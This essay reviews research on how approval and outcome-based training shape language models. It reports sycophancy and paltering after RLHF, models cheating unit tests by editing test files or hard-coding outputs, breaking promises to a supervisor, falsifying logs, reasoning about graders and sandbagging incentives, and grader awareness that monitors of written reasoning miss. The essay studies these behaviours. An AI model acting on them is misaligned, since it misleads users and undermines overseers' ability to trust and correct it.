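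$$G=\sum_i\lambda_i R_i,\qquad G_O=\sum_i\epsilon_i R_i.$$

For example, take a rater who gives 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for a polished one, but tends to assume that polished answers are correct:

| Reply | Worth by the rater's own values | Rater's belief that it is correct | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rough but correct | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| polished but wrong | 1 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

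This rater cares more about truth than about polish, yet training on the scores would favour the wrong answer.

If a developer knew what the rater believed, they could work backwards from the rater's scores to the rater's values. Suppose the rater values correctness at $a$ and polish at $b$, and thinks an unpolished answer is 30% likely to be correct and a polished one 90% likely. If the scores are 0.6 and 2.8, then $0.3a=0.6$ and $0.9a+b=2.8$, so $a=2$ and $b=1$. But if the rater believed that polished answers were always correct and unpolished ones never were, the scores would be 0 and 3, which fit any values with $a+b=3$. Lang and Forré prove, in theoretical work, that the values are recoverable when the rater's beliefs vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. They suggest using large pretrained models to represent what raters believe. If that worked, a readable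 human view inside a language model would help developers infer raters' values.

Language models can exploit human evaluators' mistakes. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and others, in which models misled people who lacked the time or expertise to judge answers and programs properly. These people overestimated how well the models had performed.

Even raters who understand a reply correctly can reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), the early study *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that people's preference for agreement remained after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

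Shapira and colleagues work out when this preference changes a model. Let $P$ be the probability that raters prefer a given reply that agrees with a user's false belief to a given reply that corrects it. Reward models usually assume that the log-odds of this preference equal the difference between the two replies' rewards. On average, agreement therefore earns more reward than correction if

$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P}{1-P}\right]>0,$$

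where the average runs over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply. A small amount of training then increases agreement if $B$ is positive and reduces it if $B$ is negative.

Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs and still teach a model to correct people. Suppose they choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. Then $B$ is about −0.09, because the strong preference against agreeing in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preference for it in the other nine.

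Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with the reward models. Agreement scored higher on about 30–40% of the prompts. When they sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, taking more samples increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Overall, though, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version it started from.

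Shapira and colleagues also suggest two reasons why a rater might reward agreement. The rater may like a supportive reply without sharing the user's belief, which would strengthen an approval feature, or may hold the same false belief, which would strengthen the human view. They conjecture that the second effect is larger when people rate replies to their own prompts. A tester could separate the two effects by having some raters rate replies to their own prompts and others rate replies to strangers' prompts.

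### A shop assistant that stops checking

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration that approval training can change what a model says. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech made without regard for whether it is true. In the main task, an assistant in a virtual shop helps a customer choose among three products. The customer can see only the prices and asks about a feature, such as a screen's resolution. Each of the 1,200 scenarios has three versions, in which the assistant is privately told that the cheapest product has the feature, told that it lacks the feature, or told nothing either way.

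They compared small open models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature:

| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| the product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To test whether the model had become confused or had stopped reporting what it believed, Liang and colleagues calculated an index,

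$$1-|r(p,y)|,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives a statement in a multiple-choice question, $y$ is 1 if the model asserts the statement to the user and 0 if it denies it, and $r$ is the correlation between them. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. Consistent lying would also score 0, because the claims would still depend on the beliefs. After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285.

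The index can rise without any change in belief. Suppose a model gives half of the statements a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. If it asserts 90% of the likely statements and 10% of the unlikely ones, the index is 0.2. If training makes it assert all of the likely ones and 80% of the unlikely ones, the index rises to 0.67, though no probability has changed. Liang and colleagues interpret their result this way, suggesting that the model still represented the truth but was less committed to reporting it, much like Bottman and Oblomkov's models that learned to bluff.

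This supports one part of the hypothesis, that a model's own estimate has less influence on its output after approval training. It is weaker evidence about the activations, because a multiple-choice answer is also an output that training may have affected. Whenever the assistant had the relevant fact, it was in the prompt, so "belief" here mostly means reading the prompt correctly. The customer had no opinion about the product, so the experiment compares the model's own estimate with the approved answer and doesn't test the human view.

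The shop is also an unusually bad setting for raters because they reward an answer before they can check it. A rating given after the product arrived would be much closer to an outcome and would make a good comparison. The effects were smaller on broader tests. Liang and colleagues counted four kinds of misleading language, which became 27–58 percentage points more common in the shop and 8–10 points more common across 2,400 scenarios with other assistants.

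Paltering, one of the four, is a problem for truth probes. It means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. Paltering became more common after RLHF, and the associated harm to customers' decisions nearly doubled. A probe that reads one statement at a time would not flag such a reply, because each statement in it is true.

However, raters can often check the answer or already know it. For example, an informed rater will mark down the famous misconception that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. This may partly explain why chat models beat pretrained ones on TruthfulQA, as Evans and colleagues found. If so, approval training would reduce imitated falsehoods, but only those that raters recognise.

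### The truth direction before and after

If approval training made truth less prominent inside a model, a truth probe built before that training might stop working. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They compared each pretrained model with a version further trained only to imitate worked examples (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and with the developer's finished chat model.

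The truth direction was the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. The directions from the three versions were very similar. On six sets of statements, a probe fitted on pretrained Llama classified the chat model's activations about as accurately as a probe fitted on the chat model itself. The largest difference was 3.8 percentage points, and the pretrained model's probe did better on three of the six sets. Steering the chat model along the pretrained model's direction also worked as well as steering it along its own.

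The direction for refusing requests changed much more. Adding the chat model's own refusal direction to its activations made it refuse all of the harmless requests in the test, but adding the pretrained model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Although raters tend to approve when a model refuses a harmful request, much of the change probably happened before any training on preferences, because the direction from the SFT version made the chat model refuse 98% of the harmless requests.

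The stable truth direction supports using frozen probes, especially since Nabi found that a direction for topic turned sharply. It is much weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because Du and colleagues used simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, and a direction for the human view would have passed the same tests. A feature can also keep its direction while accounting for less of the variance or having less effect on ordinary replies.

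The study can't isolate the effect of training on human approval either, because the finished chat models had gone through every stage of their developers' later training. Isolating it would require running the same comparison on disagreement questions immediately before and after a stage that used human ratings.

### Looking for an approval feature

An approval feature has to predict a rater's reaction even when that reaction has nothing to do with truth. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find one. In one task, they trained small models to write positive film reviews. The reward was the sum of the sentiment scores that human annotators had given each word.

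They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features that are easier to interpret, on the five layers that training had changed most. A probe on these features estimated the reward implied by the activations, and it relied on features similar to those GPT-4 identified as relevant to the task. But pretrained models already represent sentiment, such as the positive meaning of "great", so the probe may have relied on features that existed before this training. Showing that the training created or strengthened an approval feature would require running the same probe on the model before training.

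In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained and finished models in five families. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that the answer is C or a fake earlier answer from the model. For each of seven cues, they subtracted the average activation when the model kept its correct answer from the average when it followed the cue.

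In the finished models, the resulting directions predicted whether a model would give in to a misleading cue, with an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.82 on datasets not used to find them. Subtracting a direction from the activations restored the right answer in 7–20% of the cases where a cue had misled the model. Subtracting a random direction did so in under 5%, so the models use these directions.

Four of the five pretrained models rarely gave in, which left too few cases to compare. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested whether the pretrained models' activations could predict which prompts the finished models would give in to. Some of those questions might be harder, so they subtracted the AUROC they got with the cue removed. The remaining signal was 0.01 to 0.09. They compared this with the finished models' AUROC, which was 0.20 to 0.31 above chance, and concluded that later training amplifies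 the directions three- to fivefold.

I think this overstates the change, because they corrected only the pretrained models' numbers for difficulty. For a user's direct suggestion, the cue closest to sycophancy, the AUROC rose from 0.70 before later training to 0.83 after. Subtracting the same baseline of 0.54 from both gives 0.16 and 0.29, so the signal less than doubled.

A direction for giving in might represent the user's wishes, or just how unsure the model is of its own answer, so it is also not quite an approval feature. If one approval feature caused all of these mistakes, similar cues should share a direction. But the directions for a user's suggestion and for the model's own supposed earlier answer had cosines between −0.25 and 0.40.

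Gupta and colleagues also followed OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released a version from each training stage. The share of questions on which a cue misled the model rose from 5.3% to 57.7% during SFT, before any preference training. The directions after SFT were already close to the final ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.83.

### Which stage makes models sycophantic?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of three open models. One test pushed back against right answers in mathematics and medicine. Another asked for a view after the user had stated an opinion, and a third looked for flattery and excessive validation in personal advice. Two of the models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, had an RLVR stage after preference training:

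| Model and test | After SFT | After preference training | After RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3, gives up right answers | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| OLMo 3, adopts the user's opinion | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| OLMo 3, personal advice | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3, gives up right answers | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Tülu 3, adopts the user's opinion | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3, personal advice | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

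Across all three models, including SmolLM3, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, and the average change was only 0.3 percentage points. RLVR raised it by an average of 2.9 points in the six comparisons above, mostly because of one large jump in OLMo 3. A simple reading of the two hypotheses would predict the opposite.

Yang and colleagues also scored the training data along a direction for sycophancy in each model's activations. In all three models, the replies that preference training favoured scored higher on average than those it discouraged, so that stage pushed the models toward sycophancy. But the SFT data scored about as high per example, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The direction may partly detect a cheerful tone, since text with words such as "glad" and "fun" scored highest.

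We can learn little about *human* approval from these results, because people didn't choose most of the preferred replies. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe how OLMo 3's developers built its preference data. For 125,000 pairs, the developers took the preferred reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000 pairs. A GPT model also judged the pairs for Tülu 3. Human approval could instead have influenced the models through SFT, because much of that data was written by other language models that had gone through preference training themselves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

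Blank and colleagues used a narrower test than Yang and colleagues. The user objected once after OLMo 3 answered a factual question correctly. The model gave up its right answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% after, and RLVR left the rate about the same. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3 points, but the objections in their test escalated over four rounds, which may have left little room for a further increase.

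The preference data contained no examples of a model giving in to objections. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was usually asking for an update. The result depended on which models had written the replies. The large Qwen model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on the preference data produced a rate of 35% when the large model's replies were preferred, and 0.6% when Blank and colleagues swapped the labels to favour the small model's replies.

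Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even if no one rewards sycophancy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes each preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, without using a reward model. If different writers produced the preferred and rejected replies, the trained model comes to resemble the first writer more and the second less over many pairs, even in ways that no single pair shows. A test of human approval should therefore use the same model to write both replies in each pair, so that only the raters' choices distinguish them.

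#### Influence and firmness

The studies also disagree about where sycophancy begins because they measure different behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measure how firmly a model holds its answer separately from how much a suggestion moves it. The first measure, the *gap*, is the right answer's lead over the suggested one, in log-odds, before the suggestion. The second, the *push*, is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

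Suppose a model favors the right answer by 2 points and a user's suggestion of a wrong answer reduces that lead by 3, so the model changes its answer. If training raises the lead to 5 and the suggestion's effect to 4, the model keeps its answer, even though the suggestion influences it more. Counting changed answers would make this model look less sycophantic.

Across 13 versions of models from five families, the pretrained models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to a claim from a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this order and greatly widened the gaps between sources. A pretrained model therefore has some representation of whose opinion counts, which is part of what representing a human view requires.

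*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) finds that when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, but every later version gave them up more often. Tülu 3 gave in most often after supervised fine-tuning and less often after preference training, while OLMo 2 gave in more often after every stage. Models with the same pretraining also gave in on different questions, so the details of later training seem to matter more than whether it includes a preference stage.

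Even for a pretrained model, the measured share of right answers it gives up depends on the test. Yao and colleagues read a single letter from a multiple-choice answer, and found that pretrained Llama 3.1 gave up at most 20% of its right answers after the bare objection, however firmly it held them. Yang and colleagues judged free-form replies to increasingly forceful rebuttals, and found that the same model gave up 59%. A tester should use the same conversation at every stage, and report the gap and push as well as the share of changed answers.

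### Are reasoning models less sycophantic?

RLVR usually doesn't discourage a model from deferring to users, even though a program checks the answers and agreement earns no reward. The typical training problems contain no opinion from the user, so a habit of deferring never lowers the model's reward. This explanation is consistent with the small changes after RLVR in Tülu 3 and in Blank and colleagues' test of OLMo 3. It doesn't account for OLMo 3's large rise on opinion questions, and Yang and colleagues don't identify the cause of that rise.

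These were ordinary chat models, but *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* examines models built to reason at length. These reasoning models did worse when a user endorsed, without giving a reason, a false answer that was easier to justify. They also became less likely to mention considerations against that answer, so the user's view affected the written reasoning itself. The post does not examine activations, and the models may have represented the missing considerations without writing them down.

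The post argues that pretraining and reasoning training both aim at truth, while training on instructions aims at preference. Its evidence is that pretrained models were the best judges of other models' replies, followed by reasoning models and then chat models. But it scored the judges by their agreement with LMArena, a ranking based on people's votes between chatbot replies. That agreement is closer to a measure of approval than of truth.

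Training a model on the Brier scores of its forecasts made it less inclined to sacrifice accuracy for acceptability on other kinds of question. This is some evidence that outcome-based training can weaken the influence of approval beyond the training task. The evidence is limited because a language model judged the replies, and about half of the post's tests of transfer between different measures showed no benefit or a worse result.

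Written reasoning does not by itself make a model's answers honest. When Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to reason before it answered, empty rhetoric increased by 20.9 percentage points and paltering by 11.5. They changed the prompt rather than the training, but the result shows that a model can use its reasoning to make a misleading answer more persuasive.

A better experiment would add a user's wrong suggestion to half of the problems in an RLVR run, so that following the suggestion would lower the model's reward. A second run without suggestions would serve as the control. The tester would have to fit new probes on activations from the reasoning. Gupta and colleagues report that in a pilot with written reasoning, the direction for giving in was much weaker and almost perpendicular to the one they had found for immediate answers. Even if such training reduced deference to users, the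 model might defer to its grader instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 increasingly did this during reinforcement learning.

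## When a model learns its grader instead of the world

A program's check is closer to the truth than a rater's opinion, but a model never receives an outcome directly. Its reward depends on tests of whether its code works, a camera that shows whether the diamond is safe, or a question's resolution rule for whether an event happened. Training on outcomes may therefore strengthen the model's prediction of what its grader will accept, instead of its own estimate of what is true.

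Suppose a model has to write a function that identifies leap years. Every fourth year is a leap year, except that a century year counts only if 400 divides it, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. Many people know only the part about every fourth year. A developer might grade the function with tests for 2023 and 2024, and later add one for 1900:

| What the program does | Tests for 2023 and 2024 | Test for 1900 | Answer for 2028 |
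| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| applies the full rule | passes | passes | right |
| counts every fourth year | passes | fails | right |
| says "yes" only for 2024 | passes | passes | wrong |

The extra test catches the popular error, as we would hope from outcome-based training. But the program that returns "yes" only for 2024 still passes, even though it is wrong about almost every leap year and the popular rule is wrong only three times in 400 years.

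A model that writes such a program may have learned a fact about the tests and still know the full calendar rule, or training may have changed what it treats as true. The passing program looks the same in both cases, so it can't show which one happened.

Even rare grading errors can matter if the model can predict them. In the model of competing sources, on a yes-or-no question with such an error, the source that predicts the grader gets a reward of 1 and the model's own estimate gets 0. With $\beta=0.05$, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the grader's answer on these questions by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, however few of them there are. Their rarity only slows the learning, because few sampled answers reveal the error. A grader that is right 99% of the time might therefore cause no trouble in a short experiment and a lot in a long one.

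### Reasoning about rewards during o3's training

Models sometimes reason in writing about their graders. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI counted how often its reasoning model o3 did this during a part of training that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. Many of the test scenarios came from earlier work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

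In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the story to choose a move. OpenAI uses the word for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt, such as guessing how someone will score the answer. An automated monitor flagged the samples in which the model's written reasoning contained metagaming.

A narrower count included only remarks that the scenario looked like a test of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. On alignment tests, the share of samples with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. On capabilities tests, that share stayed at zero, while the broader count rose on both kinds of test.

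Longer reasoning, which would give a model more chances to mention grading, does not explain the trend. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, the share of samples with metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Counting fixed keywords would have missed part of the change, because words such as "scoreboard" and "watchers" were rare at first and, as they became more common, referred more often to something outside the scenario.

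More reasoning about grading did not always go with worse behaviour. In a scenario built around a survey on power-seeking, misaligned actions ended up about as common as they had been at the start, and successful cheating stayed very rare across the training tasks. The later training that produced the released o3 had mixed effects:

| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after later training | Misaligned actions, before and after |
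| --- | --- | --- |
| an impossible coding task | 62.1%, 58.3% | not given |
| a quiz where a high score blocks the model's release | 23.5%, 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |
| a log with values over the limit | 54.9%, 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |

In the log scenario, the model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about grading. OpenAI cannot yet tell which.

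These counts are one sign that the grader became more salient, but they don't show that the model's estimate of any fact got worse. When a model writes that an invented scenario looks like a test, the statement is true, and a model with a more accurate estimate of its own situation would write it more often.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure this from behaviour. A model is reward-seeking, in the paper's sense, to the extent that changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards changes what it does.

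Højmark and colleagues use further training to change what a model believes its grader prefers. Stating the preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve it or suspect a test. They have a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that present an invented claim as fact, then train the model under study to predict the text. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, so the model under study can't simply copy the behaviour.

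Changing a model's belief about what graders reward is not enough to show whether it is trying to satisfy them. If a model comes to believe that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and starts to use them, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In preliminary experiments, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents about an EU law. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and followed it.

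The documents therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and that another party $D$ prefers the opposite, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of a copy's answers that have the feature, then

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,\,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},\,D_f).$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. If 90% of the first copy's answers use list comprehensions and 30% of the second copy's do, the gap is 60 percentage points. A rate that is already near 0 or 100% has little room to move, so the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mostly compares the two rates in log-odds. If $R_1$ is the first copy's rate and $R_2$ the second's, the gap is then

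$$\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

which is about 3.0 in this example.

The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU regulation that should matter little to a model writing code. The features were coding style choices with no right answer: list comprehensions or loops, double or single quotes, and handling errors or stopping at them. Each side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents, with 10 million tokens in total.

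### What rose during training, and what did not

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3's capabilities training, which are versions of the model saved at different points in the run. With three features, six pairs of parties and two directions, each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap rose against each of the other parties. The table gives the probability, calculated from the samples, that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first:

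| Test | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership | Grader against the EU regulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| coding after a promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| standard programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |

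Although the gap rose on average, it did not clearly rise in every case. In the ethical dilemmas, the gap against users probably shrank. On the programming exercises, which most resemble everyday coding, the evidence for a rise was weak for every party. In the remaining ten tests, the probability of a rise was above 0.95 in 20 of the 30 comparisons. The three comparisons without the grader changed much less, although the preference for users over the EU regulation very probably rose too (0.980).

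These probabilities account only for sampling error. The evidence comes from a single training run, with one trained copy for each setting. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within 6 points of each other, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

Memory is hard to rule out as an alternative explanation. Every checkpoint could recall the grader's preference when the researchers asked directly, but later checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often while writing code. Among the fifth of samples with the longest reasoning on the ten added tests, the share that mentioned these claims rose from about 1% to 11%.

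The researchers then kept only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the average gap still rose against each party, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this filter removed at least 98.9% of the first checkpoint's answers on each of the ten added tests, and it kept answers that recalled only the grader's preference. A model that recalled the grader first would show a larger gap even if it gave both parties equal weight. That would still be a change in salience, because the grader would have become easier for the model to recall.

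### Honesty, cheating and validation

The same method can test whether honesty depends on the grader. In this version, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who demand honesty, or the reverse. The model then faced a coding task that required a certain tool, and could get access only by promising a supervisor not to use it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

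| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at about the same high rate before training on any documents. Believing that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty did little to stop this, while believing that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it. A test on falsifying regulatory reports showed a similar pattern. These results show that the grader influences the model's actions, but they don't test the model's estimate of the world, because breaking a promise isn't a mistake about a fact.

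To check that the gap reflects what a model is trying to satisfy, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. The version trained to please the grader had an 81-point gap against users on list comprehensions.

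On three other tests, however, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had leaned further that way, and training moved it towards users, but not far enough to reverse the lean. The change in the gap is therefore a more reliable measure of training's effect than whether the gap is positive or negative.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, supplied two more models, which it had trained with reinforcement learning on unit tests until they cheated by editing the test files. For list comprehensions on short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15, which matches Redwood's impression that this model had taken up cheating less strongly. The documents mentioned none of the tricks these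 models had learned, so cheating on tests seems to have come with a wider tendency to follow the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also includes a real case of a wrong program passing a unit test. In one coding task, a test required a different output from another test for the same input, so no program could pass both honestly. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b passed the impossible test 39% of the time, and the ordinary version passed it 16% of the time. Both versions edited the test file in only 2% of cases. The cheating version instead added a special case to its program that returned the wrong value for that input.

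### An evaluator that does not know the answers

A unit test at least runs the program. If the grader is a language model that only reads the answer, a model can earn rewards by writing something convincing. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics without giving the grader the answers. The grader was the same model, which received the problem $x$ and the solution $y$ and had to say whether the answer was correct. The reward was

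$$r(x,y)=\log p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y).$$

Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in a run that used the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the answer or stating that it was the only logical conclusion. Averaging the verdicts of four different evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The model of competing sources predicts this kind of reversal when training continues long enough.

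A few true answers were enough to stabilise training. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator could see the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, and fell only slightly at 1%. An invented example shows how so few labels can matter. Stock phrases raise the evaluator's probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 on problems the model gets wrong. On an ordinary prompt, this raises the reward by $\log(0.99/0.90)$, or about 0.1. If an evaluator that sees the true answer gives the wrong one a probability of 0.001, the reward on that prompt falls by 6.8. With labels on 10% of the prompts, the average loss is 0.68 and the average gain 0.09, so the phrases lower the average reward. With labels on 1%, the loss is 0.07 and the gain 0.09, so the two nearly cancel.

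In the main experiment, the evaluator changed along with the model, so by the end the model was approving its own wrong solutions. The grader's verdict seems to have replaced the model's estimate. But most of the group of four evaluators also accepted such solutions, and three of the four never changed during training. The phrases may therefore exploit a common weakness in how language models judge text. Asking the trained model to check an answer without the phrases would show whether it could still tell correct answers from wrong ones.

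### Grader awareness in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the developer's report on the new model, describes a tendency to reason about how its outputs will be graded. It calls the effects on behaviour modest and the trend worth watching. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card also reports that a monitor of the model's activations detected grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

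Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, examines the activations in more detail. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to turn the activations at 50 random tokens from each coding episode into short written descriptions. Claude then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader.

This awareness was most common in training environments that Anthropic had classed as high-risk because the model might exploit a language-model grader. Most descriptions mentioned only that a grader existed, but some indicated that the model was shaping its work to suit the grader. Both kinds of awareness became more common during training, and the model almost never mentioned either in writing. A monitor of its written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes, so counts like OpenAI's may miss many cases in newer models. The descriptions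 can be wrong, but directions built from contrasting prompts gave similar results.

Anthropic also steered the activations away from grader awareness in these environments. The model then became less likely to flag small decisions as judgement calls, advertise its good conduct or announce that it was following instructions, and its reward fell. The content of its solutions mostly stayed the same, although Anthropic did not quantify this. So by the steering measure of salience, the grader influenced the model's output, mainly how the model presented its work.

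Grader awareness was low in real use inside the company. Rewriting training prompts to look more like real use reduced the same habits but lowered grader awareness only modestly, so the habits must also depend on other cues. Anthropic measured this on a version of the model that differed in important ways from the released one. It has since reported that cheating on rewards becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it is fixing or removing training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

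### Is this just reading the question?

Critics argue that much of this is ordinary inference about what a task requires. A model receives only text, and has to work out who might have written it and what they would count as a good answer. A student does something similar when checking how many marks a question carries. The model can't see whether the author meant the grading to be part of the scenario. Two people could write almost identical prompts, one expecting the model to consider how they will assess the answer and the other hoping that it won't.

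The same critics point out that models that often cheat in scored tests may rarely do so when discussing software design with a user. Such a model may have learned one way to behave when a task looks like an exam and another for everything else. Some apparent reward-seeking may also be habit rather than an attempt to work out what someone wants, as when a model keeps advertising its honesty after a user has asked it to stop.

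The objection is strong against counts of written remarks, and OpenAI describes metagaming as broadly useful reasoning that is not harmful in itself. But one of OpenAI's comparisons is harder to explain this way. In two versions of the quiz scenario, the model read in its prompt that it was being evaluated. In one version a high score would block its release, and in the other a low score would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to score badly on purpose.

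The grader gap is even harder to explain as the model reading the question, because both copies receive the same prompt and differ only in what they believe the two parties want. A fixed habit would not produce a gap either, because both copies would have it. But the choice of style is an easy one for the model, since working code serves the user about as well with either kind of quotation mark. The broken promises are better evidence of reward-seeking because the model had made an explicit commitment.

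### Knowing the grader or believing it

Any capable agent must be able to predict a grader. This ability threatens a model's own estimate only if the grader's verdict changes what the model treats as true. The grader gap can't measure this for coding style, which has no true answer, but a tester could adapt the method to a factual question.

The leap-year example would work. One set of documents could describe a widely used set of tests with a known bug that treats 1900 as a leap year, and the other a set of tests without the bug. Both would state the real calendar rule. The tester would then ask each copy for code that has to pass those tests. Separately, with no mention of grading, the tester would ask how many days after 28 February 1900 the first of March fell. The answer is one, but it would be two if 1900 had been a leap year. A truth probe on the claim that 1900 was a leap year would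 give a further reading. Comparing the copies would show what the bug had changed:

| Code follows the bug | Date answer and truth probe follow the bug | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | the model doesn't recall the bug, or doesn't act on it |
| yes | no | the model knows its grader and keeps its own estimate |
| yes | yes | the grader's verdict has replaced the model's own estimate |

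The documents have to identify the bug as an error. Most graders are usually right, so a sensible model would treat an unexplained verdict as evidence about the calendar. If its estimate then changed, the model would be reasoning well from misleading evidence.

This would test a model at one point in its training. To measure the effect of training, a tester could train two copies by reinforcement learning on the same questions, one with an exact checker and the other with a checker that makes a predictable mistake on a small share of them. Both copies would then answer questions that depend on the facts the faulty checker gets wrong, with no reward for their answers. If the second copy repeated the checker's mistakes there too, the faulty checker would have damaged its estimate of those facts. If it repeated them only in graded answers, it would have learned the mistakes as facts about the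 checker.

A truth probe alone would be weaker evidence because it can detect information that no longer appears in a model's answers, as with Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing models.
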